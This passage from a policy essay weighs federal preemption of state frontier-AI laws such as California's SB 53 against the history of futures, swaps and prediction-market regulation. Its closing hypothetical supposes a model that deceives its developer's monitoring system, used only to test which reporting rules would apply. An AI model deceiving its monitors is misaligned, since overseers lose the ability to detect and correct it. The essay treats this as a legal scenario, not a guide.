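States can act when federal officials can't or won't. After Congress excluded state securities commissioners from futures regulation in 1974, Texas's commodity fraud cases fell nearly to zero, while the CFTC had too few investigators to take over. A federal AI regulator might have enough staff and still lack the will to act. Bullock wrote in July that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce at the time, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, although Lutnick's department would administer the new rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state AI laws would be a "generational mistake" because states have been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled.

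State officials may also notice a problem first. Texas investigated option sellers before the CFTC existed, and California wrote safety rules for frontier AI before Congress did. Bullock found that the June draft took some transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law, SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had passed in its original form, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress would have had less experience to draw on. Hung (2026) wrote that the moratorium's ten-year ban threatened to "erase the space for any local voice".

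State law can also protect people when a federal agency changes its policy. Michael Selig testified at his nomination hearing that he would defer to the courts on prediction markets, according to Route Fifty's *Feds want to stop states regulating, blocking prediction markets* (2026). As CFTC chairman, he then sided with the exchanges against the states. The CFTC was not enforcing its own ban on gaming contracts, so state gambling laws were the main remaining obstacle to sports contracts. Lipton (2026) argues in *How the Federal Rules for Prediction Markets Fall Short of State-Level Gambling* that federal rules have fewer safeguards on bets, odds and addiction than the state laws they would displace.

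Supporters of state authority also argue that Congress should make such a large change openly. *Prediction Markets and the Limits of Federal Power* cites *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), in which the Supreme Court required Congress to be unmistakably clear before displacing state authority in an area of traditional state concern. The article adds that many Native American tribes have agreements with states that give the tribes exclusive rights to certain kinds of gambling. A federally listed sports contract bypasses those agreements without either party's consent. State AI laws do not rest on comparable agreements, but a vague federal AI statute could also override state decisions that Congress never discussed.

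By July 2026, 26 states were in litigation against prediction-market companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Almost two dozen Democratic senators had asked Selig not to intervene. Lawmakers in both Republican and Democratic states, along with the privacy group EPIC, have defended state AI laws. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz proposed a bill to repeal the executive order against those laws (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

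History also gives reasons to doubt the states. For eight years, New York could have regulated some credit default swaps as insurance but did not. Many states also tax sportsbooks, and the Cablefax column accuses them of protecting that revenue. That charge is harder to make about laws like SB 53, which do not tax AI companies.

### Whether a working federal regime replaces the state rules

The history of futures regulation suggests five questions about an AI preemption proposal. One is whether the proposal replaces the state rules it removes with a working federal regime. Congress did not have one ready in 1974, when the CFTC lacked the staff to police off-exchange sellers, or in 2000, when no agency was responsible for the whole swaps market. It did better in 2010 by adding rules on clearing and margin.

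The 2025 moratorium offered almost no federal rules in return. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both offer a replacement, although much of it would take time to build. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office that would have become a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum standards for safety plans and rules for licensing the organizations that check the largest developers. No one knows how many qualified organizations will apply. Under the bill, Congress's auditors at GAO would report every year on whether there are enough of them and whether they are independent of the industry.

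Bullock argues that Congress should start soon because an agency needs years to acquire technical expertise. The CFTC's early years support this argument, but they also suggest leaving state law in force while the agency develops that expertise. Congress could do this by delaying preemption on each subject until the federal rule on that subject takes effect.

An expiration date would also help, as it did in 1978, when Congress had to review the arrangement because the CFTC's first authorization was ending. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act has no expiration date. If the federal system failed, states would have to persuade Congress to change a law that companies would by then be defending.

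### Whether antifraud law and state enforcers survive

When Congress shielded swaps from state gambling laws, it kept general antifraud law in force, and the FRONTIER Act's savings clauses would do the same for AI. The Act would also let state attorneys general enforce its federal rules, much as Congress let states enforce the CEA in 1978. In 1982, Congress went further and let states use their own securities laws again. The FRONTIER Act would not go that far, so California could enforce the federal reporting rules but probably not its own reporting rules.

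Antifraud law would also do less for AI safety than it did for commodity customers. Boiler rooms lied to almost everyone, so a law against lying covered most of what they did. An AI developer could describe its safety tests truthfully and still release a model that helped someone attack a power grid. The bill also preserves negligence suits, but victims could usually sue only after the harm.

If a developer published a safety plan and secretly ignored it, a state might still treat the broken promise as deception under antifraud law, even if federal law barred the state from requiring the plan. But a developer could avoid much of that risk by promising very little, if no one could require it to promise more.

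### Whether companies owe anything for their protection

A federal license protects a futures exchange from state law and also imposes duties on it. In 1982 Congress applied the same idea to off-exchange sellers by letting states pursue those who failed to register.

The FRONTIER Act does not make protection from state law depend on meeting federal duties. If a large developer never published the safety plan that the Act requires, section 9(b) would still protect it from any California rule the section displaced, and California could sue only under the federal Act or the state's general laws. By contrast, a silver dealer who ignored the registration rules in 1983 would have lost all federal protection from state law.

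Congress could limit preemption to developers that have registered with the Commerce Department and filed a safety plan. According to the bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would already have to register and the department would keep a public list, so anyone could check whether a company qualified. Making preemption depend on full compliance would work less well, because it might be unclear whether state law applied until a court decided, perhaps years later, whether a company's plan was good enough.

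A registration condition could also favor large companies. The exchanges gained power over their competitors when they won control of price quotations in 1905, and established AI developers could likewise gain if smaller companies found it hard to obtain the same protection from state law. Cheap, optional registration for small developers would reduce that problem, and those that chose not to register would remain under state law.

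### How far the definition can stretch

Congress defined "swap" with banks in mind, and fifteen years later Kalshi used the definition to sell football contracts in states that prohibit sports betting. AI companies would have a similar incentive to test the limits of any preemption clause.

Bullock says no existing federal preemption clause uses the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent. He expects judges to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. A court could likewise treat a rule for chatbot operators as a rule for developers if the only way to comply were to retrain the model.

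On this reading, the June draft would have displaced much more than the three state laws on frontier AI. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Several states' child-safety rules for chatbots might also have been preempted.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but its clause on incident reports is much broader than the federal duty that would replace them. The clause covers a developer's reports to any government about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase that includes minor incidents. The federal duty applies to "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or harm from a catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously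 injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A state might want to require AI developers to report to its health department when a chatbot persuades an adult to take a dangerous dose of medicine. Read literally, section 9 could block that rule, even though a single poisoning is far too small to count as a federal catastrophe. The savings clause for children would not protect the rule because the victims are adults, nor would the one for general laws, because the rule targets AI developers. A court might read section 9 more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but litigating the question could take years.

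The drafting could be much simpler. The bill already defines "critical safety incident", so Congress could bar only state reporting rules for the same incidents. Bullock calls this "one-to-one preemption", meaning that Congress removes a state rule only where it supplies a federal rule on the same matter. He thinks most AI safety advocates who opposed the June draft would have supported it, or at least stopped opposing it, if it had clearly limited preemption in this way.

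### Whether an agency can preempt without Congress

Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures and swaps, but the agency has not been able to get the same result in every state. When New York and Wisconsin sued prediction-market companies in April 2026, the CFTC sued each state four days later, according to Pryor Cashman's *Game Over for State Gambling Laws*. Garman, in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, warns that one of the three petitions now before the Supreme Court would not let the justices decide whether the Commodity Exchange Act expressly preempts state law.

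Harper thinks the exchanges' preemption argument is probably right but calls the CFTC's own lawsuits "bunkum". The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's supremacy clause does not itself create a right to sue, so he thinks an exchange should raise preemption as a defense when a state takes action against it. The CFTC won an injunction against Arizona, so at least one judge did not see this as an obstacle, but the same objection could arise if the Justice Department claimed that existing federal law preempts a state AI law.

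The agencies dealing with AI have a weaker legal basis than the CFTC. The Biden administration tried to base reporting requirements for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, but *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock 2025) notes that the Commerce Department, not the FCC, has historically used that statute's power to gather information. Bullock knew of no similar authority for the FCC. The CFTC has had this much difficulty even with an explicit grant of jurisdiction, so the FCC would probably have more without one.

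Federal pressure can still influence state legislators. The threat to withhold broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. Legislators had no official list of what to avoid, because the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered "onerous". Legislators in other states went ahead with new bills. Executive pressure seems likely to make the patchwork of state AI laws more uneven, since states differ in how much they need the money.

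### One developer under four approaches

Suppose a California company has trained a model using more computing power than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Over three years it has earned $3 billion and spent $4 billion on AI, so it would count as a large developer under the Act but not as one of the very largest. It publishes a safety plan under SB 53. During ordinary work, the model deceives the company's monitoring system, seriously enough that both SB 53 and the Act would require a report.

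The answers in the table are only the most likely ones, because no court has interpreted any of these proposals and Trahan has not published the text of her revision.

| Approach | Can California require the safety plan? | Can it require the incident report? | Do its employee protections apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Probably not for three years | Uncertain | Probably |
| Section 9(b) as introduced | No, if the sponsors' reading prevails | No, if the sponsors' reading prevails | Probably |
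| Federal floor | Yes, where more protective | Yes, where more protective | Probably |
| Executive action alone | Yes, unless a court rules otherwise | Yes, unless a court rules otherwise | Yes, unless a court rules otherwise |

The June draft defined development as work done before a model's deployment and exempted "post-deployment activities". If the deception happened after release, California could argue it was still entitled to a report. The company would also have federal duties, and the Commerce Department could require a more detailed plan than California does. When the three years ended, California could presumably enforce all of SB 53 again, unless Congress had extended the ban.

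Timing matters most under section 9(b). If the FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, and a court accepted the sponsors' view that it displaces SB 53, California would lose the power to enforce its planning rule that day. The Commerce Department would have until late August to write minimum standards, and the company would not owe a federal plan until March 1, 2028. The company might leave its old plan on its website for that year, but if it broke the plan's promises, California would have to rely on general antifraud law. If the court instead decided that "new" obligations meant only those adopted after the Act, SB 53 would survive and the company would eventually have to follow both laws.

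Under a federal floor, the company would probably write one plan that met both sets of rules. The federal standard would matter more for the plan's quality, but California might still protect employees better. Bullock criticized the June draft for protecting only employees who reported a violation of federal law, although a model can become dangerous without anyone breaking federal law. A floor would let California protect an employee who reported such a danger, even if the final federal bill did not. The company would pay for some duplicate paperwork, and it could still face a stricter California rule later.

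Executive action alone would not change the company's duties. The Justice Department could sue California, but the company could not defend itself against a state penalty by citing an executive order. If the administration withheld broadband money from California, the company would still have to produce the report. Until a court or Congress intervened, the company's safest course would be to keep complying with SB 53.

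### Where the comparison with futures breaks down

An exchange has a license, a list of products and a rulebook, so a court can usually tell whether a trade took place there. AI is a general technology that hospitals, banks and schools use in activities that states already regulate. The argument for one expert regulator is weaker for AI as a whole, because no agency could be expert in all those activities. It remains fairly strong for frontier development, which involves few companies and similar technical questions. Vague definitions are also more dangerous for a technology this broad, since a company could claim that many kinds of state rules are rules about its model. A narrow federal law would still leave businesses with a lot of work. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* notes that companies using AI would still need to track their systems and review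 the risks.

Tying federal protection to a license would also be harder for AI than for futures. The Chicago Board of Trade could cut off a bucket shop's access to its prices, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies. Regulators could still use registration to identify who built a model and who should report on it, but it would give them less control than they have over an exchange.

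Most losing bettors lose their own money, although their families and creditors may suffer too. But an AI model could help someone injure people in another state who have never used it. Disclosure and antifraud law would do little for these people because they never relied on the AI company's promises. They are more like the public when AIG failed, and federal capital and margin rules would have been more likely to prevent that failure than state bucket-shop laws.

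The risk to outsiders strengthens the case for national safety rules, since Ohio can't count on California to protect Ohioans. But that risk supports a federal minimum more clearly than a federal maximum. If California demanded better protection against stolen model weights, people in Ohio could benefit too. A federal maximum would be easier to justify if state rules conflicted or if one state's precautions made a model more dangerous elsewhere. Neither problem is obvious in SB 53, which mostly requires plans and reports.

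State gambling laws were old when Congress displaced them, while the main state laws on frontier AI date from 2025 and 2026. States therefore can't claim as long a tradition of regulating AI development, and a court may be less willing to presume that Congress wanted to preserve these laws. States have a stronger historical argument for their negligence, civil rights and child safety laws, which are much older than AI. No one can yet show that SB 53 has made a model safer, and the new laws have almost no record of enforcement, whereas Texas could point to 84 indictments of option sellers.

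The age of the gambling laws also weakens the comparison from the companies' side. Dealers wanted protection in 1992 partly because a nineteenth-century rule could void a swap. SB 53 poses no similar threat to a developer's contracts. It also addresses AI specifically, so companies face less risk that a court will apply it to a product legislators never imagined. Legal certainty was a good reason to shield swaps, but it is a weaker reason to displace laws that tell developers fairly clearly what to publish.

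Congress has also usually been slower to correct its mistakes than AI is to change. It took eight years to let states apply their own laws to off-exchange commodity sellers again, and ten to repeal most of the swap exclusions of 2000. Many generations of AI models could be released during a similar delay. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expects more capable models to make the risks harder to deny. A broad ceiling could leave the whole country with rules written for the models of 2026.

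Fast change also strengthens the case for a federal agency that can update its rules without waiting for Congress. But an agency can leave an outdated rule unchanged, as the CFTC did for fifteen years with its ban on gaming contracts. Even the June draft's three-year limit might be too long. In December 2025 the Trump administration was trying to remove state AI laws as obstacles to innovation, and six months later it was itself restricting a model because of what the model could do.
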